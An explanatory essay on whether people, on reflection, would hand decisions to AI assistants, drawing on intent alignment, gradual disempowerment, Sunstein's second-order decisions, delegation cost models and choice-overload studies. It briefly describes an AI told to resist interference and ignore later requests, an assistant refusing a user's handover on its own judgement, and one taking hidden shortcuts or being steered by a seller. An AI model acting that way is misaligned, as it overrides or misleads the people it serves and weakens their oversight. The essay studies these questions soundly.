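# Choosing not to choose: whether people would, on reflection, hand their decisions to AI

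## Stated and reflective intent when a person asks an AI to decide

Choosing not to choose means deciding to let someone or something else decide. People have long done this with doctors, fund managers and spouses, and they can now do it with AI systems, which act on accounts and files as well as giving advice. Whether people would still want this after thinking it over concerns both human decision-making and AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want.

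A woman comes home tired, with a half-finished tax form and two insurance renewals to deal with, and tells her AI assistant to run her finances from now on and stop asking her about them. She is the principal, the person or institution on whose behalf an AI acts. If the assistant accepts, it becomes her delegate, the one who makes a decision for someone else. Her stated intent is what she asks for, in the words she uses at that moment. Her reflective intent is what she would want after informed and unhurried thought, which nobody can tell from the request alone. Once rested, she might want exactly the same thing, or she might want the assistant to pay the bills without telling her but give her a say in anything that affects the house.

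If the assistant takes over her decisions because she asked it to, that is a requested takeover. In writing on AI safety, "AI takeover" usually means that machines seize power from people, but here she hands the decisions over and can open the app tomorrow and take them all back. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a request that could not be taken back in this way. Where safeguards are weak, a single motivated person with a capable enough system might cede control to it by telling it to resist interference and ignore later requests. At the start of 2025, there was limited evidence on how many people would want to do this.

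### How reflection entered the definition of alignment

The usual definition of intent alignment comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano (2018) described an AI as aligned with an operator H when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He used the term "alignment" in that post, but by the time of his interview on the podcast AXRP (2021) he was calling the same idea "intent alignment".

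Christiano's definition of alignment concerns an AI's motive, not its knowledge or skill. Suppose an assistant buys apples because it thinks H likes them, but H prefers oranges. Christiano still counts the assistant as aligned because it was trying to do what H wants. He means the definition de dicto (the AI aims at "what H wants", under that description), not de re (the AI aims at the particular things H wants).

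The definition also covers asking questions. On his account, an aligned assistant decides whether to ask H about buying apples or oranges by weighing how much the choice matters to H, how confident it already is, and how annoying the question would be. It can get this wrong, for instance by misjudging when it may interrupt. The tired woman has told her assistant a lot about how annoying she finds questions, but nothing about the other two factors. If the assistant applies "stop asking" to a new mortgage as well as a small bank charge, it has mistaken her impatience with questions for a statement of what matters to her.

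The definition leaves open what "wants" means. Christiano finds "what H wants" even more problematic than "trying", and he counts clarifying it as part of the alignment problem. His post doesn't settle whether the assistant should act on what the woman wants at nine in the evening or on what she would want after a free Saturday with the paperwork.

Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, notes that an AI can be intent-aligned with someone without sharing that person's values, a distinction he thinks people sometimes overlook. An assistant that shared the woman's values would value her having a hand in her own affairs if she did. A merely intent-aligned assistant protects her control over her money only as far as she wants it to, so that protection depends on what she wants and in which sense of "want."

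The idea that "what she wants" might mean what she would want on reflection predates Christiano's post. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), an early essay on what a very powerful AI ought to aim at, begins with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's request his decision, and uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B, which he would have asked for had he known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky thinks that giving Fred box A does not help him.

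Cases where a person only lacks facts are easier. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill a man named Steve, supposedly to protect other people but really because he hates him. Fred believes that hatred is never a reason to kill. He hopes to outgrow his hatred, and if he did he would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. Reflection in this sense includes people's wishes about their own wishes. The woman with the tax form might know everything about her pension and still wish she were someone who looked after it.

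Yudkowsky proposed an AI that would act for humankind as a whole, doing what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together, so far as their wishes would then agree. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement he wrote with other editors, describes people who know everything the AI knows, think as fast as it does, and have perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. Reflective intent is far more modest. It is what one person would want on one matter, given a reasonable amount of information and time.

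Even the modest notion is easy to abuse, because anyone who wants to overrule a person can claim to know what she would really want. Yudkowsky recognizes this risk and measures how far an extrapolation is from the person's actual decision. At a short distance, she would readily agree once someone explained it to her. At a medium distance, she would first need long education and argument, and at a long distance she would find it incomprehensible. He holds that a friend who helps should not go beyond what the person would readily agree to, since people extrapolate badly and are too fond of meddling in each other's lives. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should defer to him. Yudkowsky makes an exception for superhuman helpers. In his view, a genie that warned Fred, got shouted at, and then granted a deadly wish would have done something close to murder.

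A household assistant is somewhere between the friend and the genie, probably closer to the friend. It could tell the woman that handing over the mortgage is a bigger step than handing over the phone bill. If she listens and repeats her request, it becomes hard to justify refusing her by appealing to her reflective intent.

### Gradual disempowerment

One household handing its budget to AI is a small matter, but the larger worry is what happens when households, firms and ministries all hand decisions to AI, each for its own good reasons. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people might lose their influence over society by gradually relying more on AI, without any system ever seizing power.

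Kulveit and colleagues see two reasons why economies, cultures and states currently serve human interests tolerably well. People steer these systems openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers, officials and audiences, and this pushes them to serve human interests even when nobody is steering. The second influence is easy to miss because no one has ever seen a society without it.

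AI that replaces human labour and thought would weaken people's influence over both the economy and the state. Wages make up about 60% of American output and consumer spending about 70%, so what people earn strongly affects what the economy makes. Without wages, most people would lose that influence. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to answer to them less, and a government that lived on taxes from AI profits would be in much the same position. Companies that gain from replacing people would also have the money to push politics and public opinion towards more replacement, and if the state shared out the proceeds, people would then depend on its goodwill. If this went far enough, people could no longer command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way. That could happen amid general prosperity, or people could end up struggling to feed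 themselves.

Kulveit and colleagues state that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent this. One reason is competition between firms and between states, in which those that insist on strict human oversight lose ground to those that let AI systems decide. An AI that does exactly what its owner wants does not relieve that pressure, and may add to it by being so useful. The other reason is that a whole economy or state can drift away from human interests while every AI inside it "successfully follows the local specification of its goals".

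The case is mostly conceptual, and its weakest step is probably the one from "most people lose influence" to "no one has any". The owners of AI-run companies might keep the gains and the power. That would be bad too, and *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) finds this danger in aligned, very powerful AI, because whoever controls such a system could take control of everyone else. But it is not the outcome Kulveit and colleagues have in mind, and it would need different remedies.

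The woman's request is not by itself a case of disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that delegation alone does not amount to permanent disempowerment. People who delegate may keep real decision rights, other options, and institutions able to revise the arrangement, and they are permanently disempowered only if these stop offering a realistic way back. Still, many of the steps that Kulveit and colleagues fear would look like her request to the person taking them.

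### The reply that people would not want this

Kulveit and colleagues write about designers' intentions, which can vary widely. One reassuring reply is that things would go differently if AI systems followed the reflective intent of the people they serve. Hardly anyone who saw where the handovers were leading would want that outcome, so an AI that followed reflective intent would decline the handover or at least slow it down. It might pay the woman's bills, for example, but bring the large decisions back to her whether or not she felt like making them. On this view, gradual disempowerment would itself be a failure of alignment, because AI systems would have done what people said instead of what they would have wanted on reflection.

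Parts of this reply are easier to find than a source that asserts all of it. *Misalignment or misuse?* comes closest to stating it plainly. It presents the thought that an AI whose final goals correspond to human goals would not disempower humanity, because doing so would conflict with those goals. The paper does not endorse this thought, which it qualifies with "so the thought goes", and it moves straight on to the dangers that remain. The thought also concerns an AI that has human goals as its own, which Carlsmith distinguishes from intent alignment. The paper's example, an AI that protects people from harm and therefore does not wipe them out, shows little about control, because a person can be kept from all harm and still decide nothing.

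In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) anticipate the objection that intent alignment already implies preserving human agency. On this view, a person who asks an AI to cure cancer also implicitly wants it not to strip people of their power over the world. They reject the objection because they think preserving agency has to be a separate and primary goal, and because most safety research does not interpret intent that way. Neither point weakens the objection much. The first restates their conclusion, and the second is about researchers' habits, which tell us little about what people want.

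Their better argument is that AI systems shape the intentions they later serve. Mitelut and colleagues simulated people taking recommendations from AI systems that were truthful and did not coerce anyone. The simulated people's goals and values could still change drastically, even when the AI's influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than the other influences on them. We cannot tell from simulations of simple learning agents how strong this effect is in real life. But it complicates any reliance on reflection, because the woman may well do her unhurried thinking with the help of the same assistant she is considering putting in charge.

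Yudkowsky leans towards the reassuring view that people would, on reflection, refuse to hand their decisions to AI, but he does not predict it. He treats an AI that keeps people safe at the cost of their liberty as the work of a designer who copied only a few human values, and he lists keeping humankind "ultimately in charge of its own destiny" among his motives. He also suggests that people's extrapolated selves should find it much easier to stop something than to start it, which would favour caution about any handover, though he makes this rule optional later in the essay. But he writes that once an AI had worked out what humanity would want on reflection, that volition could go on to write its own superintelligence, legislature, constitution or god. He can even imagine turning the world over to a volition he does not understand, as long as he understands the reason for doing it.

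A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, expects the solution to come from corrigibility, roughly an AI's readiness to let people correct it, and adds that Christiano means something else by the word. An AI built to keep people able to correct it would presumably do so whatever they wanted on reflection, so the proposal would not depend on guessing what they would want.

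It is unclear whether anyone holds the strong claim that informed and unhurried people would always oppose such a takeover, but the reassuring reply depends on it. The claim covers two different cases. One is humanity's permanent loss of influence, which most people would presumably reject on reflection, although the *International AI Safety Report* records that some AI researchers think humanity should cede control to superior AI systems. The other is a woman who hands her budget over to an AI and can take it back. The claim could be right about the first case and wrong about the second, because people sometimes choose, after careful thought, a way to avoid making a decision themselves.

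Reflection might also fail to stop the larger process even where people dislike it. The owner of a small firm could think hard, regret the direction of her whole industry, and still hand her pricing to an AI because her competitors already have. Her reflective intent would then favour the handover, given what everyone else is doing, and an AI that declined on her behalf would be setting aside her considered judgement. Nobody yet knows the tired woman's considered judgement. If she had the facts and a free weekend, she might always turn down the takeover she asked for, or she might sometimes ask for it again.

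## Delegation as a way to avoid making decisions

Even with a free weekend for the paperwork, the woman would spend hours on policy documents, might worry about getting them wrong, and could still end up with a bad plan. People who expect this often arrange things so that they won't have to decide. *Second-Order Decisions*, by the legal scholar Sunstein and the philosopher Ullmann-Margalit (1998), is an early systematic account of such arrangements. The journal *Ethics* published the essay in 1999, and Sunstein (2023) later revised it as a chapter with the same title.

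A first-order decision is the choice itself, such as which insurance plan to buy. A second-order decision is the choice of a strategy for avoiding first-order decisions or making them easier. The term isn't exactly parallel to "second-order desire," which means a desire about a desire, such as Fred's wish to outgrow his hatred. The essay is about strategies that people settle on before the moment of choice, so that little or nothing is left to decide when it comes. The woman's request to her assistant is one such strategy, because she has chosen who will pick her insurance plan.

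Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit object to a familiar picture of rational choice, in which a person weighs the costs and benefits of each option and takes the best one. They argue that the weighing has burdens of its own, which can exceed its benefits, so that "cost-benefit analysis may fail cost-benefit analysis". People skip it for trivial choices, such as which cereal to buy, because it isn't worth the trouble, and for momentous ones, such as whether to have a child, because they are in a poor position to work out the consequences.

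People sometimes want fewer options for the same reason they delegate, which is to avoid making decisions. A menu of 500 dishes may make ordering harder without making dinner better. A shopper might decide in advance to look for shoes in only one mall, and an applicant might apply to five graduate schools knowing that she may have left out a better one.

### The eight strategies

A rule settles all or nearly all of a decision in advance. Someone who has resolved never to borrow money doesn't have to think about a car loan. Because rules aren't open to argument, they go wrong in cases nobody foresaw: a ban on dogs in restaurants also keeps out a police dog searching for a bomb.

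A presumption holds until someone shows a strong enough reason to set it aside. For example, a driver might keep to the speed limit unless she has to save a life. A presumption differs from a rule with an exception only when facts are missing. If a woman tells her assistant to "pay every bill except the fraudulent ones", it can't properly pay a bill until it has established that the bill is genuine. If she tells it to "pay every bill unless something points to fraud", it can pay at once.

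A standard is vaguer than a rule and leaves more of the judgement for later. "No pilots over 70" is a rule, and "pilots must be competent" is a standard. Judges have refused to define "beyond a reasonable doubt" as a number, such as 97% certainty, because the phrase has to apply to many crimes and many defendants. The drawback is that whoever applies it has to work out what it requires in each case.

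Routines are like habits, but people adopt them more deliberately. For example, a forgetful man locks his office every time he leaves, even for a few minutes. Heuristics are mental shortcuts, such as voting by party in a local election when voters don't recognize the candidates' names. People take small steps when they make a limited, reversible decision and postpone the larger one. In the essay's example, Jane lives with Robert before deciding whether to marry him.

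Picking means taking an option without a reason for preferring it to the others, whereas choosing, in this strict sense, means deciding for reasons. Ullmann-Margalit drew the distinction in 1977 with the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. Shoppers pick among toothpastes because choosing every item for reasons would take too long. People also pick when the options are so different, or so terrible, that they don't know where to begin. Whether someone takes a job in Florida may then depend on whether the day is sunny. Sunstein (2015), in *Behaviorally Informed Health Policy?*, counts picking as a form of active choosing, in which people are required or asked to make the choice themselves. So an employer who requires new staff to name a health plan before they start work can't be sure that they have reasons for the plan they name.

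The woman is using the last strategy, delegation. For example, one spouse leaves the investments to the other, and the US Congress leaves groundwater pollution to the Environmental Protection Agency. The delegate's power can range from that of a consultant, who only advises, to that of a trustee, who has full authority. In a looser sense, people also delegate to chance, by drawing a card, or to their future selves, by putting a decision off. Someone may put a decision off because she expects to know more later, or to be less tired and under less pressure. If the woman leaves the tax form until Saturday, she is delegating it to a future self who is closer to her reflective intent.

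### Thinking beforehand and thinking on the spot

Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit sort the strategies by when the thinking happens. "High" and "low" stand for the total burden of deciding, whoever bears it.

| | Little thinking at the moment of choice | Much thinking at the moment of choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Little thinking beforehand** | Low-Low: picking, small steps, various heuristics, some standards | Low-High: delegation |
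| **Much thinking beforehand** | High-Low: rules, presumptions, routines, some standards | High-High: Hamlet, characters in Henry James, dysfunctional governments |

Rules and routines suit people and institutions that face many similar decisions. An army with a constant stream of new recruits doesn't want each of them to work out what to do, so its officers decide once for everyone. Some errors are tolerable if deciding each case separately would overwhelm the system.

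Delegation is Low-High because it shifts the thinking to the delegate, who may do a great deal of it, while the delegator does little before or during the choice. If the delegate already knows the subject or likes this kind of work, delegation is closer to Low-Low. An AI system that can compare forty policies in a minute would presumably also be close to Low-Low, which is a large part of its appeal.

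The 1998 essay offers almost nothing in defense of the High-High cell, in which people think a great deal both before and during a choice. Sunstein is a little more favorable in the 2023 version. He thinks this much thought may be reasonable when the choice is whether to leave a marriage or start a war, and he allows that some people enjoy making decisions.

### Decision costs and error costs

The essay's rule for choosing among the strategies, described there as somewhat crude, is that rational people try to minimise the sum of decision costs and error costs. Decision costs are the burdens of deciding, including time, money, boredom, anxiety, expected regret and guilt. Error costs are the losses from decisions that fall short of the best outcome, however one defines "best", and depend on the number, size and kind of errors. If there were no decision costs, people would do best to consider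 every case on its merits. Sunstein (2014), in *Choosing Not to Choose*, still held that whether people should choose or choose not to choose depends largely on these two costs.

One qualification that matters especially for the tired woman is that people may want relief from responsibility for a decision even when they would make it correctly. Jean Bodin, the sixteenth-century French jurist, defended independent judges partly because they would let a king escape blame for unpopular but necessary judgements. Modern politicians have a similar reason to leave interest rates to a central bank. In private life, Sunstein tells of a friend, a behavioural economist, who chose where the two of them would have lunch for years before admitting that he hated doing it. Sunstein's 2015 chapter also cites an experiment by Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher as a demonstration that people delegate to avoid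 responsibility.

Sunstein added in 2023 that people sometimes want to keep a decision even though someone else would make it better. A person may want to decide for herself how she spends the next year but be glad to hand over a boring financial matter. He treats responsibility as different in kind from the two costs. But decision costs already include guilt and feelings of responsibility, so anyone adding up the case for delegating has to avoid counting them twice.

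People's need to plan is another reason to depart from the rule. They have to know in advance what counts as a crime, so legislatures write criminal law as rules even where a wise judge could decide each case correctly and at no cost.

### When to delegate

People tend to delegate when deciding is especially hard on them, intellectually or emotionally, and when a delegate is likely to make far fewer or smaller mistakes. Both conditions could hold for a tired person renewing her insurance. But she could also use one of the other strategies that Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit compare.

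Delegation is better than a rule when a person can't come up with a workable rule with reasonable effort, when she is weak-willed or open to outside pressure, or when she wants to be rid of the responsibility. A rule is better if she needs to plan, if she is confident that she can write a good one and stick to it, if she has no trustworthy delegate, or if it would be unfair to ask someone else to decide. For example, "Pay any bill under $50 without asking me" is a good rule that anyone can follow without using judgement.

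How delegation compares with picking or taking small steps is less clear. Delegation may involve more thinking in total, since a delegate can be slow, but a good delegate can give the person more confidence in the result. Small steps work better when nobody, including the delegate, has enough information, or when circumstances are changing fast. The essay supports this with the psychologist Dietrich Dörner's computer experiments, in which people tried to solve a simulated region's problems by improving the care of cattle, immunising children or drilling wells. Most of them caused disasters because they didn't see how one intervention would affect the rest of the system. The few who succeeded took small, reversible steps. Small steps can also cause harm as they accumulate, and Sunstein observes that they amount to a large, if temporary, decision to leave things as they are.

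A person can mix strategies. The woman could make a rule for small bills, hand over one of the two renewals to see how it goes, and decide about the mortgage herself.

Delegation can also be unfair. A husband who leaves every household decision to his wife may be treating her unjustly even if both agree to it. If their child has a drinking problem, leaving it to her is an abdication, because she shouldn't have to bear it alone. These objections are partly about burdening the delegate, so they lose much of their force if the delegate is software. The charge of abdication is harder to dismiss, because a father who left his child's drinking to an AI system would still be shirking his responsibility even though he burdened nobody.

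Delegation is less simple than it looks, partly because delegates must also decide how to decide. The US tax authorities, to whom Congress has delegated a great deal, like to write rules, while the National Labor Relations Board much prefers to go case by case. A wife whose husband leaves a decision to her may pass it on to her sister, and any delegate may pick an option arbitrarily. An AI assistant asked to renew an insurance policy might compare every plan on the market, renew last year's, or take the top search result. The user may think the assistant exercised careful judgement when it took a shortcut.

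The delegator also has to keep the delegate under control. The delegate may make mistakes, waste time or pursue other ends, and the delegator can't see everything the delegate does. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. The delegator can reduce the delegate to an adviser, overturn particular decisions or end the arrangement. Sometimes it is enough that the delegate knows the delegator could end it. This works on friends and government agencies, but it is much less clear that it works on an AI.

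Delegating also requires deciding whether to delegate, to whom, and on what terms. These decisions can be burdensome enough to rule delegation out, and committees often get stuck on them.

People rarely go through all of this consciously. Someone who hands over her finances at nine in the evening, for example, is choosing a strategy on the fly. The 1998 essay said this is often fortunate, since a full analysis of which strategy to adopt would bring back the burdens the strategy was meant to remove. Sunstein has since become more worried. He writes that people tend to make mistakes when they choose strategies on the fly, and that they would often do better to reflect on the alternatives. They may choose a bad strategy because they lack information, have a vivid event in mind, or are too optimistic.

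### The rule as an inequality

These conditions fit into one line. The essay contains no such formula. This is a reconstruction from its cost rule, its qualification about responsibility and its complications, with one term that comes from Sunstein's later work. A person has reason to delegate when

set-up cost + checking cost + the delegate's expected error + the value of learning forgone

is less than

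own decision cost + own expected error + the value of relief from responsibility.

An expected error is the chance of a mistake multiplied by how bad the mistake would be. Set-up cost is the effort of finding and instructing a delegate, and checking cost is the effort of keeping the delegate under control. Learning appears on the left because people who never choose don't get better at choosing. Sunstein gives this as one reason it may be right to make people choose when they would rather not. Relief from responsibility can be negative for a person who would rather keep the decision.

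The inequality is less exact than it looks. Sunstein warns that the word "sum" should not suggest a straightforward cost-benefit analysis, because boredom, money, shame and a bad outcome for one's children cannot be measured on a single scale. He calls this his most important point about the rule. The inequality can still show which considerations favor each option and where a change in the facts would change the answer.

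### An insurance plan

Suppose the woman values her time at $30 an hour and one of her renewals comes up (all the numbers here are invented). If she chooses a plan herself, she needs six hours and has a 50% chance of choosing one that costs her $400 more than the best. If she delegates, she spends an hour and a half explaining what she needs and looking over the result, and the chance of the same loss is 20%. The table also shows what happens if the seller steers the delegate, or if she chooses for herself after a few years of practice.

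| Who chooses | Time | Expected loss from a wrong plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman, without practice | 6 hours, $180 | 50% of $400, $200 | $380 |
| A sound delegate | 1.5 hours, $45 | 20% of $400, $80 | $125 |
| A delegate that the seller steers | 1.5 hours, $45 | 60% of $900, $540 | $585 |
| The woman, with practice | 2 hours, $60 | 25% of $400, $100 | $160 |

A sound delegate saves the unpractised woman $255, slightly more than half of which is the value of her time. Even a delegate no better at choosing than she is would save her $135. She would do better to choose for herself only if the delegate chose wrongly more than about 84% of the time.

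Picking at random does surprisingly well here. With only two plans, she could toss a coin, spend no time and expect to lose $200, far less than the $380 her own efforts cost her. Her six hours of study gain her nothing, because she is still wrong half the time. A random pick from ten plans would probably do much worse. But effort isn't necessarily the responsible course for people who are bad at a decision and dislike it.

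A delegate steered by the seller costs her $205 more than choosing without help, and she may not be able to tell whether hers is steered. Without practice, she should still delegate unless she puts the chance of steering above about 55%, but with practice that threshold falls to about 8%. The same assistant, with the same chance of being steered, could therefore be a sensible choice for someone without practice and a foolish one for someone with it.

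Practice cuts the advantage of a sound delegate from $255 to $35. Another 70 minutes of checking would cancel that, and so would a modest pleasure in running her own affairs. But practice never pays for itself in this example while the delegate stays sound, because choosing for herself still costs $160 a year, compared with $125 for delegating. Practice is valuable as a fallback, because if the assistant becomes unreliable or the company behind it closes, she can choose for herself at $160 a year instead of starting again at $380.

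The invented loss is realistic. *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans* (Liu and Sydnor 2022) estimates that at roughly half of the American employers it studied, the plan with the higher deductible (the amount a patient pays before the insurer does) was financially better across a wide range of health needs. Employees who chose it could typically expect to save more than $500 a year. When the gap is that clear, a person could compare the plans once, make the result a rule, and hardly need a delegate.

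Delegation is less certain to save time, at least when the person keeps the final say. *How do humans interact with algorithms?* (Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale, 2019), a randomised trial of software that helps people choose health insurance, found that personalised advice led people to switch plans more often and save money, but also to spend longer choosing. Advice of this kind reduces errors but makes deciding more work, so it would not do much for someone who is tired of making decisions. The people likely to respond most to the advice were also less likely to ask for it, so those who would gain from a delegate may not look for one.

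### How much checking is worth it

The hour and a half in the example also includes a decision about how carefully to check the delegate's work. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task himself, hand it to an AI system and check the result, or hand it over without checking. In their illustrative settings, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 8 units to him and failure loses him 6, so doing the task himself is worth 4.5 units minus his effort, and unchecked delegation is worth 3.1. If his effort exceeds 1.4 units, a rational worker with no bias or false beliefs will prefer unchecked delegation to doing the task himself, even though he knows the AI is less likely to succeed.

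His employer sees it differently. With the same settings, the employer gains 14 from success and loses 12 from failure, and always loses if the worker stops doing the task and doesn't check. The woman is both worker and employer, so this conflict doesn't arise for a policy that covers only her. It does arise if the policy covers her children, because they would bear some of the errors without saving any effort.

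In the model, it is also best to delegate a task always or never, because the gain from delegating is either positive or negative for the task as a whole. A small difference in someone's skill at spotting errors can therefore move them from careful checking to none. Real people probably change more gradually. Still, two people with almost the same abilities could reasonably end up with very different arrangements, and an observer couldn't infer from this that one of them had failed to think.

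An assistant that runs someone's finances takes many actions, and an error in one can spoil the next. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple formula for how many of these actions the person should review, offered as a concept and not as an estimate. The share depends on how the harm from one unreviewed action compares with the cost of reviewing it, and on how fast errors spread. Under the formula, the person should review about a fifth of the actions if the harm is about a third of the review cost, almost all of them if it is 0.8 of the cost, and every one if it is above the cost. A review can be worthwhile even when it costs more than the harm it directly prevents, because it also stops the error from spreading.

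These models include fewer costs than the inequality does. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), for example, works out when a person should confirm the steps of a long task, but counts only time as a cost. It proposes adding money, emotional costs and risk, and suggests compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the system seems. For the woman who asked the assistant to stop asking her, the emotional cost is the main one.

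### Whether the delegate's errors can have a number

The example assumed that someone can say how often the delegate errs. Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that for many decisions nobody can. They count acting on an AI's recommendation as delegating in the 1999 essay's sense. Much research on AI advice is about trust calibration, which means getting people to trust a system exactly as much as it deserves. In the essay's terms, this means asking whether the delegate deserves the job. Benk and Sokol object that researchers treat this as the whole problem, when a person might do better to wait, turn back or ask someone else.

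In one example, a hiker reaches a fork in the fog as a thunderstorm approaches. An AI tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it. The path has no trees, the rain gets worse, and the hiker slips and injures their head. The tool was trustworthy about which path was shorter, but the hiker needed to know which was safer.

Benk and Sokol argue that trust calibration works for small-world problems, in which people can list the possible states of the world and the consequences of each option, and the probabilities are known or can be found out. In a large-world problem people can't list the possibilities, and the statistician Leonard Savage thought it "ridiculous" to apply the usual theory of expected utility there. Benk and Sokol add that calibration needs a correct answer to compare the advice with, and a person with stable goals. If an AI system changes what its user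 wants, as in the simulations by Mitelut and colleagues, it also changes the standard by which she judges it. Bundorf and colleagues, writing about their insurance software, also worry that algorithmic advice may alter people's preferences.

An insurance plan is fairly close to a small world. The woman doesn't know her chance of needing an operation next year, but an insurer can estimate it. "Run my finances from now on" is a large-world request, because it covers decisions that neither she nor the assistant can list today. For that request, no real figure corresponds to the 20% in the table, so the inequality is only a rough guide.

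The arithmetic in this argument seems right, but the argument seems weaker as an objection to delegating. People hand decisions to doctors and trustees without knowing their error rates. They consider whether the delegate has expertise and no conflict of interest, and whether they can take the decision back. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit recommend much the same criteria, and where even a good delegate would be guessing, they advise taking small, reversible steps. Benk and Sokol's classification is also rather broad. Someone who reads a recommendation, understands the reasons and agrees with them has made up her own mind with help, and the people in the insurance trial who spent longer choosing hardly seem to have handed the choice over.

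Benk and Sokol offer a conceptual argument and no experiment. They acknowledge that if researchers judged decisions by how well people made them, they might have to call the injured hiker's choice a success, which most people would find absurd. They propose that AI systems should help with more than the choice itself. Such a system could help a person select a strategy (the second-order decision), settle on goals and criteria (the third order), and even work out whether to delegate to AI. That would be useful to someone too tired to think it through, but only if the assistant's advice is sound. If the seller influences the assistant, its advice on whether to delegate to it is likely to be as bad as its advice on insurance.

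## Evidence on choice overload and decision fatigue

The insurance example counted the six hours the woman spent and the chance that she would choose the wrong plan. It assumed nothing about how many plans she had to compare or how tired she was. Psychologists use the term choice overload for the idea that having many options makes people choose worse or discourages them from choosing at all. Decision fatigue is the idea that making one decision after another makes the later ones worse. Someone comparing forty plans at nine in the evening might suffer from both, but they are separate claims, since either effect could occur without the other.

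### Jams and chocolates

In the best-known experiment on choice overload, published in 2000, the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table with either 6 or 24 exotic jams at the entrance of an upscale grocery store. Everyone who came to the table got a coupon for a dollar off any jam of that brand. The larger display attracted more people, but only 3% of them used the coupon to buy a jam, compared with 30% of those who came to the smaller one. Iyengar and Lepper concluded that too many options had weakened people's motivation to choose.

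In another of their experiments, people chose a chocolate from a set of 6 or 30. Those with 30 enjoyed choosing more but found it harder and more frustrating, and they liked their chocolate less, rating it 5.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.3 for those with 6. At the end, participants could take their payment in chocolates or money. 48% of those who had chosen from 6 took the chocolates, compared with 12% of those who had chosen from 30.

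These results were surprising because, under standard theories of choice, extra options can't hurt, since a person can always ignore them. Psychologists have offered several reasons why they might. The best options in a bigger set tend to be more alike, which makes them harder to tell apart and makes choosing one harder to justify. The runner-up is also better, so the chooser has more to regret. People may also expect more of a large selection and be disappointed when everything in it is much the same.

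Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, tried to find out how often choice overload happens. They express each result as the difference between the small-menu and large-menu groups in standard deviations (Cohen's d). By convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large, and a positive number here means overload. The jam experiment, with 249 people, has a d of 0.77, and the chocolate experiment, with 67, has a d of 0.88.

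Replications found much smaller effects. Scheibehenne repeated the jam study in an upscale German supermarket with 504 people, twice as many as the original, and found an effect size of 0.02. Greifeneder found no difference between small and large selections of exotic chocolates, and a version with jelly beans found a slight advantage for the larger set. The procedures differed slightly from the originals, and Germans may shop differently from Americans, but Scheibehenne and colleagues found no cultural difference in later experiments that closely matched conditions in the two countries.

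Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) pooled every randomised experiment they could find, published or not, that varied the number of options. The 63 data points came from 50 experiments, in which 5,036 participants chose among things like wine, mobile phones, charities, holidays and dating partners. The small sets had about 7 options on average and the large ones about 34. The average effect (Cohen's d) was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12. They entered zero for seven experiments reported only as showing no significant difference, which would pull the average towards zero a little, though probably not by enough to matter.

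### Opposite effects behind the average

An average of zero could mean that the number of options never matters, or that having more options helps in some settings and harms in others. The results varied more than chance would explain. Scheibehenne and colleagues estimate a variance between studies of 0.12, or a standard deviation of about 0.35. If the true effects follow a bell curve, as their model assumes, about three settings in ten would show overload of at least 0.2, and about one in four would show a benefit of at least 0.2 from having more options. Both shares are probably too high, because when they left out the six highest and six lowest results, most of the variation disappeared and the average stayed at zero. The number of options seems to make little difference in most of these experiments and a large difference in a few, in either direction.

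Prior preferences account for some of this. In three experiments by the marketing researcher Alexander Chernev, people who didn't have a clear idea of what they wanted showed overload of 0.47 to 0.72 standard deviations. People who did have one did better with the larger set, by about 0.3 each time. This makes sense because someone who knows she wants dark chocolate with nuts can scan a big box for it, and a big box is more likely to contain it. Across all the studies, expertise or prior preferences shifted the effect by half a standard deviation in favour of more options.

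Overload also seems to depend on how complicated the options are. In one pair of experiments that Scheibehenne and colleagues include, a larger set of pencils made little difference when the pencils differed in one attribute, but produced an overload effect of 0.81 when they differed in six. The same happened with MP3 players described by four attributes versus nine. Another experiment found an effect of 1.21 when people chose chocolates under time pressure and almost none when they had time, but each of those two groups had only 21 people, so the size of the effect is unreliable.

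Published experiments reported effects about 0.27 higher than unpublished ones, and effects fell by about 0.05 a year as follow-up studies appeared. Scheibehenne and colleagues attribute the decline to surprising findings tending to be published first. They found no relation between the effect and either the size of the large set or whether the choice was real or hypothetical. They could identify some conditions that overload needs, such as unfamiliar options, but none that reliably produces it.

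Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman published a comment in the same issue of the journal, and Scheibehenne and colleagues responded with *Reply to Chernev, Böckenholt, & Goodman (2010)*. The exchange was about how informative an average is when some conditions push it up and others push it down. *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman, 2015) later pooled 99 observations from 7,202 people and found that overload is more likely when the choice is difficult to make (for example, because time is short), when the options are complex, when people are unsure what they want, and when they care more about saving effort than about finding the best option. Once the analysis accounted for these conditions, the overall effect of a larger selection was significant.

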